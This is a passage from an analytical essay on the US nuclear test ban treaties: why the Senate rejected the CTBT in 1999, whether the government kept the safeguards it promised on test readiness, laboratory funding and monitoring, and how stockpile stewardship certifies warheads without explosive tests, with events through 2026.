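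The rushed timetable explains less of the treaty's defeat than it seems to. Lugar complained that a process of many months had shrunk to a few days and that many senators knew little about the treaty. But Kyl later claimed that he already had 34 senators opposed by 14 September, about two weeks before Lott offered a vote. If his count was accurate, opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty, and the timetable could not have caused those senators' decisions, though it left supporters almost no time to reverse them.

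Some senators doubted that the United States could detect very small underground tests. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, warned the Armed Services Committee on 7 October that monitors were very unlikely ever to identify some tests below a kiloton as nuclear. Kimball replied that a country could not assess a modern two-stage weapon with a test of less than a few hundred tons.

Robinson's testimony came too late to explain most of the votes. According to Kimball, most of the senators supporters needed had committed to voting no before the hearings ended. But James Schlesinger had been lobbying uncommitted Republicans since August, so they could have formed the same doubts earlier. Senators looked at the same evidence and split almost perfectly along party lines, with nearly every Democrat voting yes, which suggests that technical judgement alone did not decide their votes. The split doesn't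 prove bad faith, because the parties also differed in how much risk they would accept from an arms treaty.

On this evidence, organised opposition and party loyalty probably secured enough votes to defeat the treaty before anyone could bargain, and doubts about its substance made those votes easier to win. A package of safeguards was not enough in those circumstances, but the defeat does not show whether a different package, negotiated earlier, would have worked.

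### Evidence that could settle the question

Voting records alone can't distinguish party hostility from real concern about security. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a senator who gains from denying the president a victory would reject the same treaties and demand the same concessions as a more hawkish senator with no such motive. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what senators said and wanted before they voted.

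Dated vote counts would be the best evidence of whether safeguards won votes. For 1963, a historian would want White House lists of likely votes from July, from after the Chiefs' statement of 12 August, and from after Kennedy's letter. If 15 or more senators moved from doubtful to favourable after either document, the safeguards probably decided the outcome. If the lists hardly changed, the safeguards mainly reassured senators who were already going to vote yes. Such records exist for other treaties. For SALT II, Kreps and colleagues used Carter Library memos that assessed individual senators' positions and noted which senators would follow Nunn.

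For 1999, Kyl's list of 34 names would show whether he had counted any of the senators who later asked for a delay. Those senators' private papers could reveal whether they would have supported the treaty in return for concessions. A staff memo proposing a stricter Safeguard F or money for new warheads would suggest that a bargain had been possible. A memo that discussed only the damage to Clinton would point to party hostility, while repeated references to undetectable tests would point to real doubt about verification.

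The most promising files would be those of senators who voted no but said they were open to reconsidering. Three days after the vote, Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and a Democratic colleague wrote that most senators still hoped to find common ground on a test ban. John McCain said he had to vote against the treaty "at this time" and would have preferred a delay. Shalikashvili's notes from his talks with senators in 2000 might be as useful, because he asked them what was wrong with the treaty when they no longer had a vote to defend.

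## Were the promises kept?

Since 1963 the United States has spent heavily on its weapons laboratories and on detecting other countries' tests. But it has let its ability to resume testing decline, first for atmospheric tests and then for underground ones. Paul Robinson, the former director of Sandia, was therefore wrong about most of the safeguards when he said that governments abandon them within about three years.

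The six CTBT safeguards never had legal force, but presidents and Congress did much of what they called for. Stewardship was already under way, and Congress later wrote part of Safeguard F into law. Its defence act for fiscal 2003 required the three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command to assess the stockpile every year for the president and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

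Steeves (2020), an Air Force officer, argues in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* that the safeguards the Senate attached to the TTBT in 1990 "remain legally binding". But the Senate adopted them only as a declaration. If they were binding, the government would have been in breach since it stopped testing in 1992, because the 1990 version of Safeguard A calls for underground tests.

| Safeguard | What the government funded | What it reduced or dropped |
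|---|---|---|
| A: tests, later stewardship | Underground tests until 1992, stewardship since | Tests, which Congress suspended in 1992 |
| B: laboratories and staff | Rising budgets and large new machines | Much of the workforce that ran tests |
| C: ability to test again | Pacific bases and aircraft in the 1960s; the Nevada site since | Prompt atmospheric readiness from 1969, all atmospheric readiness in 1993, a separate budget for underground readiness after 2010 |
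| D: monitoring | American sensors and research, plus a share of the treaty's network | Replacement of some ageing seismic equipment |
| E: intelligence | Mostly secret programmes | Experienced nuclear analysts, in short supply by 2009 |
| F: leaving if confidence fails | Yearly assessments, required by law since the 2003 defence act | The commitment to withdraw, which lapsed with the treaty |

### Readiness to test in the atmosphere

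The Joint Chiefs wanted Safeguard C to prevent a repeat of 1961, when the United States needed well over a year to carry out a significant test of a new design. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* attributes that delay to the decline of the weapons programme during the moratorium.

At first the government took the promise seriously. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, and the Defense Department kept a test base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and support facilities in Hawaii. They also stocked rockets on Kauai for collecting samples after an explosion. Sandia fitted out three Air Force aircraft as flying laboratories, and scientists from the weapons laboratories flew practice missions in them. Between exercises they used the aircraft to study solar eclipses and cosmic rays.

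In October 1969 the two agencies cut the programme's funding and accepted that tests would take longer to resume. They gave control of Johnston Atoll to the Air Force but kept the right to return. They stopped maintaining the stock of sampling rockets, ended their joint exercises and reduced contractor support by about half. Engineers would still develop new instruments to the prototype stage, but the agencies would not order any more until a president decided to test. Officials cited both technical reasons and budget pressure for the cuts.

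In January 1976, President Ford weakened the promise to match this reduced effort. The 1963 version had required the facilities and resources to begin atmospheric tests "promptly", while Ford's required only "the basic capability to resume" them. The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons for the change: underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular, and prompt readiness was expensive. Safeguard A had therefore weakened the case for Safeguard C, because the more the laboratories learned from underground tests, the less reason there was to pay for idle bases in the Pacific.

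In 1990 the Senate kept Ford's "basic capability" but applied it to any test that a treaty prohibited. Three years later Congress barred spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere. The members who negotiated the final bill agreed that the country no longer needed this ability.

Calling this whole history a broken promise would be unfair. Kennedy was responding to fears of Soviet surprise, and by 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Congress also ended the capability openly, by law. The 1969 cuts support the opponents' case better, because officials made them during the Cold War, while Safeguard C still called for prompt readiness. But by then the programme had lasted about six years, twice as long as Robinson's rule would allow.

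### How long an underground test would take

After the 1992 moratorium, Safeguard C applied mainly to underground tests in Nevada. In November 1993, a month after a Chinese test, Clinton signed a directive requiring the government to be able to test on two to three years' notice. The official notice period has barely changed since, but officials have applied it to different kinds of test.

| Year | Time needed | What the figure describes |
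|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 24–36 months | Clinton's target |
| 2002 | 24–36 months | Reported state of readiness |
| 2011 | 6–10 months | A very simple test for political purposes |
| 2011 | 24–36 months | A fully instrumented test of a complex stockpile problem |
| 2011 | Up to 60 months | Tests to develop a new capability |
| 2022 | 36 months | A test of an existing weapon with limited instruments |
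| 2025 | 24–36 months | The target, unchanged |

The George W. Bush administration wanted to be ready to test sooner. In January 2002 a Pentagon official announced that the Energy Department would speed up its readiness programme, which some critics saw as approving tests in advance. A report summarised by the Arms Control Association recommended 18 months, the least time in which scientists could evaluate a fault, propose a repair and carry out a test to certify it. Being ready within six or 12 months would mostly have helped a president who wanted to test for political reasons. It would also have meant a "substantial diversion of personnel and facilities" at the laboratories, taking people away from stewardship, so a stricter Safeguard C could have damaged Safeguard A.

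The faster timetable did not last. Since the 2010 fiscal year, the NNSA has paid for test readiness through its general research programmes rather than a separate budget. This makes it hard for Congress to see what readiness costs or whether spending is falling.

President Biden's 2022 requirement was also less demanding than it looks. It allowed 36 months for a test with limited instruments, whereas in 2011 the Energy Department thought it could do a very simple test in under a year. It also assumed that someone would first remove the legal and regulatory obstacles. A 2012 National Academies study found that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a return to testing more than technical work would. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

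Steeves is less confident about the technical work. He found that Nevada still had 33 holes drilled for tests, which could be used if they remained open and stable. But the large crane needed to lower a device into a hole had been salvaged. The cables designed to stop radioactive gas from escaping had been lying in the desert for almost 30 years, and no company made them anymore. Manufacturers would also have to relearn how to make the grout and epoxy that seal a shaft.

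People would be harder to replace. At the height of testing, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 in Nevada worked on the programme. Wendee Brunish, who had led the Los Alamos group responsible for containing explosions underground, told Steeves that the expertise to design and check containment would soon be "almost non-existent". A mistake would also affect more people, since the population of greater Las Vegas had grown from 700,000 in 1992 to 2.7 million.

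The NNSA answers that its staff practise the necessary skills in other work, especially subcritical experiments. The government had conducted 28 of these by August 2014 and only six more by May 2024, though in 2023 officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The experiments train people to fire explosives and take measurements, but not to drill a deep shaft, lower a device into it or seal the shaft against a nuclear blast. The annual rehearsal that Barry Hannah suggested in 2009 would have covered those steps.

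The official estimate of 24 to 36 months is hard to trust because it has stayed the same while equipment decayed and experienced staff retired, and the government has not checked it by carrying out a test. Sceptics want a more demanding target. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) urged the government to survey what remained and restore the ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years. The Heritage Foundation has asked for six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

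### Money and people at the laboratories

The government did better on funding the laboratories. From fiscal year 1996 through 2008, Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the weapons account, which pays for stewardship. This averaged $5.3 billion a year, compared with the $4.5 billion a year planned in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave an average of 1.9 percent more than presidents requested, and from 1997 the appropriation grew by about 5.2 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

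The money paid for the machines the laboratories had said they needed in place of tests, including the laser at Livermore, an X-ray facility at Los Alamos and a series of supercomputers. In fiscal year 2008, the laboratories received $3.3 billion from the account.

Spending has continued to rise. The account reached $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2016, and President Obama requested $9.2 billion for the following year (Congressional Research Service). For 2026 the NNSA requested $30.0 billion, although this total also covers non-proliferation work and naval reactors (Congressional Research Service). The request included $4.2 billion for stockpile research and engineering, $1.1 billion more than the agency had requested a year earlier.

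These totals are an imperfect guide to Safeguard B because the weapons account also pays for factories, buildings and new warheads. For example, the 2025 request proposed $715 million more for infrastructure and operations than Congress had provided the year before, but $106 million less for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities*. The agency's head stressed production when he defended its work to Congress in April 2026. Williams (2026) reported that the agency had finished the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early, though none of the safeguards since 1963 had promised faster production.

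Under Safeguard B, the government also promised to attract and keep talented people, but it did less well at this. Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of a "serious brain drain" of veteran designers and technicians. George Miller, then director of Livermore, complained that cuts to the computing programme were eroding the laboratory's ability to improve its weapon simulations. The director of Los Alamos said that tight budgets and rising costs threatened "the fundamental premise of Stockpile Stewardship".

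Laboratory directors have an interest in asking for more money, and some critics thought the directors could have eased the staff shortage by hiring people instead of constructing buildings. But the shortage has persisted through years of larger budgets. Fink (2024), in *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, reports that members of Congress were still worried about the NNSA's ability to hire and retain staff.

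### What the monitors can detect

Safeguards D and E promised better monitoring and intelligence. The most visible result is the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, although other countries share the credit for it. President Obama asked Congress for $33.0 million towards the network in the 2016 fiscal year. The Trump administration rejected ratification in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear weapons policy, but promised to keep supporting the network, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPR Rejects CTBT Ratification; NNSA Shortens Testing Readiness Timeline*. Opponents of the treaty could support the network because its data are useful to the United States whether or not the ban takes effect.

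The United States also has its own detection system, which the Air Force runs on a secret budget and which draws on an open network of 152 seismic stations. By 2009 parts of the open network were in poor condition. One of its two main types of seismometer had been out of production for ten years, and the other's failure rate had tripled. A 2004 report had found that the number of scientists trained to work on such instruments had "dwindled to nearly zero". A Pentagon advisory panel found a similar shortage of experienced nuclear analysts throughout the intelligence agencies.

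The detectors have improved. Daryl Kimball, now head of the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026 that the treaty's monitoring network was more effective than its negotiators had expected. He also said that a very small nuclear explosion might escape notice, and that even when the network records a suspicious event, its data may not be enough to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

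*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the NNSA used chemical explosives in Nevada at the end of September 2026 to imitate a nuclear test muffled by an underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. Matthew Napoli, a senior NNSA official, said engineers had prepared a very large cavity 1,000 feet underground and that the experiment had produced an "incredible amount" of data for detecting and classifying secret tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* carried his account in Turkish. The government is still paying for the kind of research Safeguard D describes, 27 years after the Senate rejected the treaty.

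### Spending without a measure of success

Treaty supporters can point to the billions spent and the new machines, and opponents to the retired designers, old seismometers and missing cables. Both sides are mostly right about the facts, but they disagree about whether those facts mean the promises were kept, and the wording of the safeguards cannot settle that.

In his 2009 study for the Congressional Research Service, Medalia attributed the disagreement mainly to the safeguards' lack of measurable targets. A congressional commission had just called recent funding for the safeguards "inadequate", but no text defined adequate funding. Medalia also considered budget totals a flawed measure, because "[m]oney measures input, not output."

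For Safeguard C, a fixed deadline for resuming atmospheric tests would have made the promise easy to check in 1963, but by 1993 it would have obliged the government to pay for something almost nobody wanted. Yet if officials may revise a target whenever circumstances change, a sceptic can reasonably call it meaningless.

The two sides also judge the promises by different standards. By 2009 opponents complained about obsolete production plants and the Air Force's careless handling of weapons, including a 2007 flight that carried six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake. These were serious failures, but no safeguard covered them. Opponents can answer that a promise to offset a treaty's risks should be judged by whether the whole deterrent stayed sound.

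The yearly assessments come closest to measuring results. Steeves counted 24 rounds of letters from the laboratory directors between 1996 and 2020, and in every round the directors reported that the country did not need to test to certify its warheads. That is good evidence that the government kept Safeguard A, although the directors were judging their own staff's work. It is much weaker evidence about Safeguard C, because a country can have reliable warheads and still be unable to test one quickly. The government could have measured test readiness by timing a full rehearsal without an explosion.

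### The order to test "on an equal basis"

In October 2025, shortly before he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was confusing because the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and it already does so without nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people expected explosions and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the Secretary of Defense did not clear this up. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that Nevadans need not worry about a "mushroom cloud" and that the tests would involve "new systems", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*.

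Trump gave the order because of what he believed other countries were doing. It did not follow the reasoning of Safeguard F, because officials had not lost confidence in any American weapon. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) reported that both the Energy Department and the NNSA had recently repeated that they had "no technical reasons" to test. Earlier that month, a nominee for an NNSA post had told senators that the yearly assessment was the process for deciding whether there was a technical reason to test, and that he knew of no plans for an explosion above ground (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025)).

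American law gives little protection against a decision to resume testing. The 1992 moratorium law prohibited underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. Treaty supporters say that its signature still binds the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by a group of organisations to a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members in May 2026, says that every signatory must respect the CTBT's object and purpose. But a country that has signed and not ratified does not have to go through the treaty's withdrawal procedure.

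Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of conducting experiments that produced a nuclear yield. In early 2026 it also alleged that China had secretly tested at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Russia and China deny the charges. According to Kimball, data on the 2020 event from the treaty's monitors and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the American claims. The American government may have secret evidence that settles the matter, but outsiders cannot check it. The dispute may also be partly about definitions, since a National Academies report found that Russia and China might regard some very small nuclear explosions as permitted.

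Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026 that the United States should respond to the Chinese tests. He put them "in the hundreds of tons" and said they created an "intolerable disadvantage" for a country that did not test. But when a senator from Nevada asked how the government was carrying out Trump's order, he replied that it had "made no decision specifically on how or what any testing program would look like". He did not rule out underground explosions but said officials had not discussed atmospheric ones, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

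Opponents think the United States would lose an advantage if it resumed testing. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that other countries would follow and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge. Siegfried Hecker has made the same argument about Russia and China, on the grounds that the United States has conducted more tests and has much better computers. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would "respond in kind" to tests by others. The Russian state news agency TASS reported that the NNSA's administrator opposed resuming tests.

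Formal policy does not yet reflect the order. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he did not plan a new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2018 review endorsed the moratorium. In early October 2026, when Napoli described the chemical explosion in Nevada, the administration had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

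If Trump's order had started the official timetable for Safeguard C, the United States would be due to test between October 2027 and October 2028. The Nevada site's ability to meet that schedule depends partly on whether it now has the crane, cables and experienced staff that Steeves found missing in 2020.

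## What the permitted research did

The amount the government spent on its promises is a poor measure of what the research achieved. Critics of the safeguards objected that the work each treaty permitted let the United States keep improving its weapons. Opponents of the test ban said that such work could fall short because only a nuclear explosion would expose some faults. The underground tests held after 1963 are relevant mainly to the first claim, and stockpile stewardship is relevant to both.

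### Underground tests after 1963

The LTBT changed where the two superpowers tested, but it did not make them test less. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963, and all of those were underground. The Arms Control Association's yearly tally gives roughly these figures:

| Country | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 350 | about 680 | 1,030 |
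| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 490 | 715 |

Counts of American tests differ slightly. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) gives 1,051, and Losey's total of 1,054 includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain. By any count, the administration kept its promise of vigorous underground testing. From 1964 to 1970 the United States tested about 45 times a year, roughly double its average for 1951 to 1958.

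Most American tests were meant to develop new designs, according to *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Holdren, Agnew and colleagues, 2002), a National Academy of Sciences review of the technical disputes of 1999. Other tests explored the physics of weapons or their effects. The laboratories held no more than one "stockpile confidence" test a year to check whether the stockpile still worked, and all but two of these used newly built weapons.

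In a 1971 statement reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said that testing since 1963 had given the country fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were during launch and re-entry. He said it had also made possible the Poseidon submarine missile and the land-based Minuteman III, which each carried several warheads. Without the tests, he thought, the country's missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets, and it probably could not have developed an effective missile defence.

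In July 1963, the Joint Chiefs set out what they expected to lose without open-air tests. Eight years later, Walske's list credited underground tests with progress in much the same areas. Teller had insisted that missile defence required atmospheric tests, so the exemption for underground tests proved more useful to the military than he had expected. But Walske claimed only that an effective defence was possible, and no one has ever had to use one against a nuclear attack.

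Walske spoke for the department that wanted the tests, so he had reason to emphasise their value. Still, his account supports I. F. Stone's charge that the arms race had moved underground. The treaty was meant as a step towards restraint, but under it the United States developed missiles that could each strike several targets. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

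The safeguards did not necessarily cause these weapons. Walske compared a country that tested underground with one that did not test at all. Without the treaty, the laboratories could also have used atmospheric tests to develop the same warheads. The exception for underground tests explains why the LTBT did so little to slow the arms race, but the demand for better missiles had other sources.

### What the ban still achieved

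Fallout of radioactive strontium had dropped by 95 percent by 1970, but older deposits remained because this form of strontium takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. The Atomic Energy Commission had publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, but Burr and Montford report that its own studies raised questions about strontium in the food supply. During the 1960s, its scientists also examined how radioactive iodine affected the thyroid.

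The improvement came because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had conducted nearly all the earlier tests, stopped testing in the atmosphere. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980; neither had joined the treaty.

The number of later tests gives a rough idea of how much contamination the treaty may have prevented. The superpowers held nearly 1,200 tests after 1963. If only a fifth of these had been in the open air, they would have added about as many atmospheric explosions as the three powers set off between 1953 and 1958. The tentative American estimate of more than 11,000 cancer deaths is for the tests of the 1950s. The comparison is crude because fallout depends on the size and height of an explosion, and nobody knows how many open-air tests the two governments would have held.

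The ban also ended tests of weapons of tens of megatons, which no one could have contained underground.

The exemption therefore removed much of the treaty's value as arms control, as critics argued, but left its health benefit almost intact, so those who called the treaty a clean air bill were also right.

### How stewardship replaces a test

After 1992 the laboratories could no longer explode a warhead to find out whether it worked. They now study the steps of an explosion separately and use computers to connect the results.

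In a modern warhead, conventional explosives crush the primary's plutonium pit until it can sustain a chain reaction. A small amount of gas inside the pit then fuses and boosts the reaction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the secondary will fail completely if the primary produces too little energy. Much of stewardship therefore aims to show that the primary will still produce enough.

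Each year, technicians begin by inspecting 11 warheads of each type for cracks, corrosion and other differences from the original specifications. Engineers test the non-nuclear parts directly, for example by exposing electronics to radiation in a research reactor.

If inspectors find a change in the nuclear parts, scientists have to judge whether it matters. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit of the agency's scientific facilities, describes the main experiments they can use:

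- **Hydrodynamic experiments** are mock implosions. Scientists replace the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction and set off the explosives around it. Under such pressure the metal flows like a liquid. A machine at Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of the implosion, which show whether the metal is collapsing into the right shape.
- **Subcritical experiments**, which take place in an underground laboratory in Nevada, use real plutonium, because a substitute does not behave in exactly the same way.
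- **High-energy-density experiments** recreate the temperatures, pressures and radiation inside an exploding weapon, but on a tiny scale. The laser at Livermore does this by heating and crushing small amounts of fusion fuel. In 2025 researchers there also exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to bursts of neutrons, to learn how a missile defence might affect a warhead (Prager and Córdova Carrizales).

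None of these experiments shows a complete weapon working. Scientists combine the results in computer simulations, which they check against records of more than 1,000 old tests. If a program reproduces the results of those tests, scientists have some reason to trust its predictions about a warhead with an ageing or replacement part, but less reason to trust its predictions about a design unlike any the country has tested.

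The laboratories express their confidence by comparing a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the secondary needs 5 units of energy from the primary and the simulations predict 8, with a possible error of 1 in either direction. The margin is 3, so the weapon should work with energy to spare. If ageing cuts the predicted output to 6.5 and raises the possible error to 1.5, the margin only equals the possible error, and there may be no energy to spare. The laboratory can then enlarge the margin by changing a part, or reduce the uncertainty with more experiments.

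Scientists relied on judgement before 1992 as well. Prager and Córdova Carrizales quote George Miller, the former Livermore director, as saying that tests alone never certified a weapon, because there were never enough of them to cover the full range of conditions. But designers could at least compare a prediction with a new explosion, whereas their successors can compare predictions about a complete weapon only with data from past explosions.

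Boosting is one difficult part of the calculation. In 2009 a physicist who advised Los Alamos and Livermore told the Congressional Research Service that two programmes to understand it better had been "crippled by lack of funding". All modern American warheads depend on boosting, so a mistake in calculating it could affect the entire stockpile.

### The W76-1 and a material nobody could make

The W76, a submarine missile warhead first deployed in 1978, shows how the methods work together. It was the most numerous warhead in the stockpile when the government began refurbishing it as the W76-1.

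Barry Hannah, who chaired the group in charge of the project, told the Congressional Research Service that his group wanted to keep the nuclear parts as close as possible to the original, because small differences there could have large effects on performance. If engineers did not fully understand how a material or part had originally been made, they copied the old process as exactly as they could.

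This was hardest with a secret material code-named Fogbank. The government had stopped making it years earlier, had kept few records of the process, and had lost most of the people who knew how to do it. Engineers built a new facility and tried to follow the old method, but the product was not right, and the trouble delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year. Los Alamos later explained that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed and that the modern process removed. Fogbank's original makers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered.

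Opponents of the test ban could cite this story as evidence for Jesse Helms's 1999 warning about rebuilt warheads. It also shows a risk in the critics' proposal to copy old parts, since a plant can follow the written instructions and still produce something different. But scientists found the cause without a nuclear test, by studying the material and its production history.

Hannah's group departed from the original W76 design by installing a better system for supplying boost gas. This increased the primary's margin, which helped offset ageing and any unnoticed effects of the new parts. Because the W76-1 was so similar to the original, the group also used inspections of the original to judge how long the new version would last. Hannah reported that the original had aged well and said he was confident in the new version.

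The Navy could instead have chosen the WR-1, a new warhead the laboratories had proposed under a programme to design replacements that would not need testing. Hannah's group preferred the W76-1, partly because it doubted that the country could make enough new pits in time. If the Navy had waited until 2020 for the WR-1 and the design had failed, the W76-1 production line would have been closed for years. The WR-1's extra safety features mattered less to the Navy than to the other services because Marines guard its warheads at their bases. The United States finished producing the W76-1 in 2018.

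The W76-1 case is good evidence that stewardship can extend the life of a tested design. It cannot show that the W76-1 would work, because nobody has exploded one. Confidence in the warhead depends on how little its nuclear parts changed and on engineers having recognised every change that matters.

### What independent reviewers concluded

The 2002 National Academy of Sciences review is the most useful check on the claims made in 1999. Its committee included former directors of Los Alamos and Sandia, a former Livermore weapons designer, and Spurgeon Keeny, who had run the Arms Control Association.

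Holdren and colleagues judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under the CTBT if the weapons complex had enough money and spent it on the right things. They rejected the argument that confidence must decline without tests. In their view, the laboratories' methods had improved faster than the stockpile had aged, so confidence in the weapons had a better technical basis in 2002 than when testing stopped in 1992.

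The committee also questioned how much tests had contributed to reliability, noting that even when the country could test freely, it had never seen a need to explode stockpiled weapons at regular intervals. This is consistent with Helms's figures on tests after deployment, because he was counting designs with problems, while the committee was describing routine checks. But the committee's account makes it less likely that frequent tests of old warheads would have made the stockpile much more reliable.

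The committee largely agreed with the critics about the big new machines. It wrote that the laser, the X-ray facility and the supercomputers would help attract scientists and might offer more ways to deal with future problems. But it gave higher priority to skilled people, inspection, the ability to rebuild parts, and larger margins in the primaries. It warned against letting the machines crowd out such work, or letting confidence appear to depend on whether they met their targets.

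The committee did not share the critics' fear that stewardship would produce new kinds of warhead. It thought that without tests, the laboratories could certify new nuclear components only by accepting much less confidence or going back to simpler designs. It expected any weapon entering the stockpile to use a nuclear design with a "credible test pedigree", meaning one closely related to designs the country had already exploded.

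In 2012 a second academy committee also concluded that the country could maintain its weapons without testing if the money and commitment lasted. Its main worries were about people and management. The National Academies' chapter on these concerns, *Sustaining U.S. Technical Capabilities Under the CTBT*, reported that 40 percent of essential workers at the laboratories were over 50, up from 34 percent ten years earlier. Between 2002 and 2010 the number of employees working on integrated computing had fallen by half at Livermore and by two-thirds at Los Alamos. That decline threatened the laboratories' independent checks of each other's calculations.

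The committee also criticised how the government supervised Los Alamos. Only three of the 18 performance goals in the laboratory's contract for 2009 concerned its technical mission, and they accounted for less than a third of the fee the contractor could earn. The committee preferred the British approach. As an exercise to train its designers, Britain's weapons establishment had designed a complete warhead that the government had no intention of building. The committee saw this as a way to keep people who could recognise a fault, though treaty critics would see it as weapons development.

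### How long plutonium lasts

Plutonium is the part of the stockpile that worries scientists most, because its decaying atoms release energy that knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. Some of this damage repairs itself as atoms settle back into a regular arrangement. Scientists need to know when the remaining damage will reduce the primary's margin too far, and the answer differs from one weapon to another.

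In 2006, JASON found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, at least twice what the critics had assumed in 1999 when they proposed a smaller programme. After 2010, however, scientists began to see some effects of ageing, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in samples they had aged artificially.

Congress asked for a new assessment. In 2019, JASON and the NNSA agreed to divide it into two phases because the subject was too large for one summer. The result that year was a short letter urging the government to resume making pits "expeditiously". Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the NNSA used this letter to help justify its production plans. The United States had made only 31 pits for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011, all at Los Alamos, and Congress wanted the country to be able to make 80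 a year.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), completed in March, reported the first five years of results from a ten-year research plan. It found that the plutonium was changing gradually, but not enough to raise doubts about how the weapons would perform now. JASON expected better estimates for each weapon by 2030 and recommended establishing pit production as a precaution.

These findings do not support a claim that the stockpile urgently needs a nuclear test, but they leave open whether it will need one in the long term. The NNSA released only a two-page summary of the full report. JASON also warned that some statistical estimates of ageing relied on historical data not collected for that purpose, and it called for rigorous outside review of those estimates. Scorpius, an accelerator that will X-ray subcritical experiments in Nevada, should show how old and new plutonium behave under compression,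 but it is behind schedule. JASON wanted experiments with the new equipment to begin before 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035.

### The most recent assessments

The laboratory directors again certified the stockpile for 2025–2026. In March 2026, senators asked Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, whether the military needed nuclear warhead tests, and he endorsed the directors' finding. According to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026), he cited the judgement of the Energy Department and the Pentagon that existing methods were enough to show the warheads were reliable.

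Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a similar answer on 13 May. He said the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had certified the weapons on the basis of "non-explosive testing". Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, said his agency carried out more than a thousand such tests a year. TASS reported their testimony in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. TASS is a Russian state agency, but *Wright* (Salem, 2026), a report in the American trade press, confirms the main point.

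Both men also said that the president might order a test for other reasons. That March, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno complained that alleged Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), but he did not claim that any American warhead was faulty. So even officials of an administration considering new tests were not making the technical argument that opponents had made in 1999.

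This agreement is significant because Wright and Williams could have made a resumption of testing easier to defend by reporting a fault. But the directors' letters are secret, so the public has to rely on officials' summaries. A director might also certify this year's stockpile despite serious worries about the distant future.

Some critics think the laboratories aim for more certainty than deterrence requires. According to Prager and Córdova Carrizales, a typical standard is 90 percent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 percent of what its designers specified. They argue that no adversary would attack the United States because it suspected that some of thousands of warheads might fall short of that standard. Williams similarly told the senators that adversaries had "no question" about how well the weapons worked. A military planner who has assigned one warhead to a hardened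 target might still want the extra certainty.

### New warheads without new tests

Since 1992 the United States has changed many of its weapons, sometimes giving them new military uses. The table lists the most important cases.

| Weapon | What changed | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B61-11 bomb | Existing bomb in a hardened case, for buried targets | In service since the late 1990s |
| W76-1 | Refurbished submarine missile warhead | Production finished in 2018 |
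| W76-2 | Version of the W76-1 with a much lower yield | Deployed by early 2020 |
| B61-12 and B61-13 bombs | Refurbished bombs with guided tails | First units finished in 2021 and 2025 |
| W80-4 | Refurbished warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile | In development |
| W87-1 | Modified warhead with newly made pits | In development |
| W93 | New submarine missile warhead | In development |

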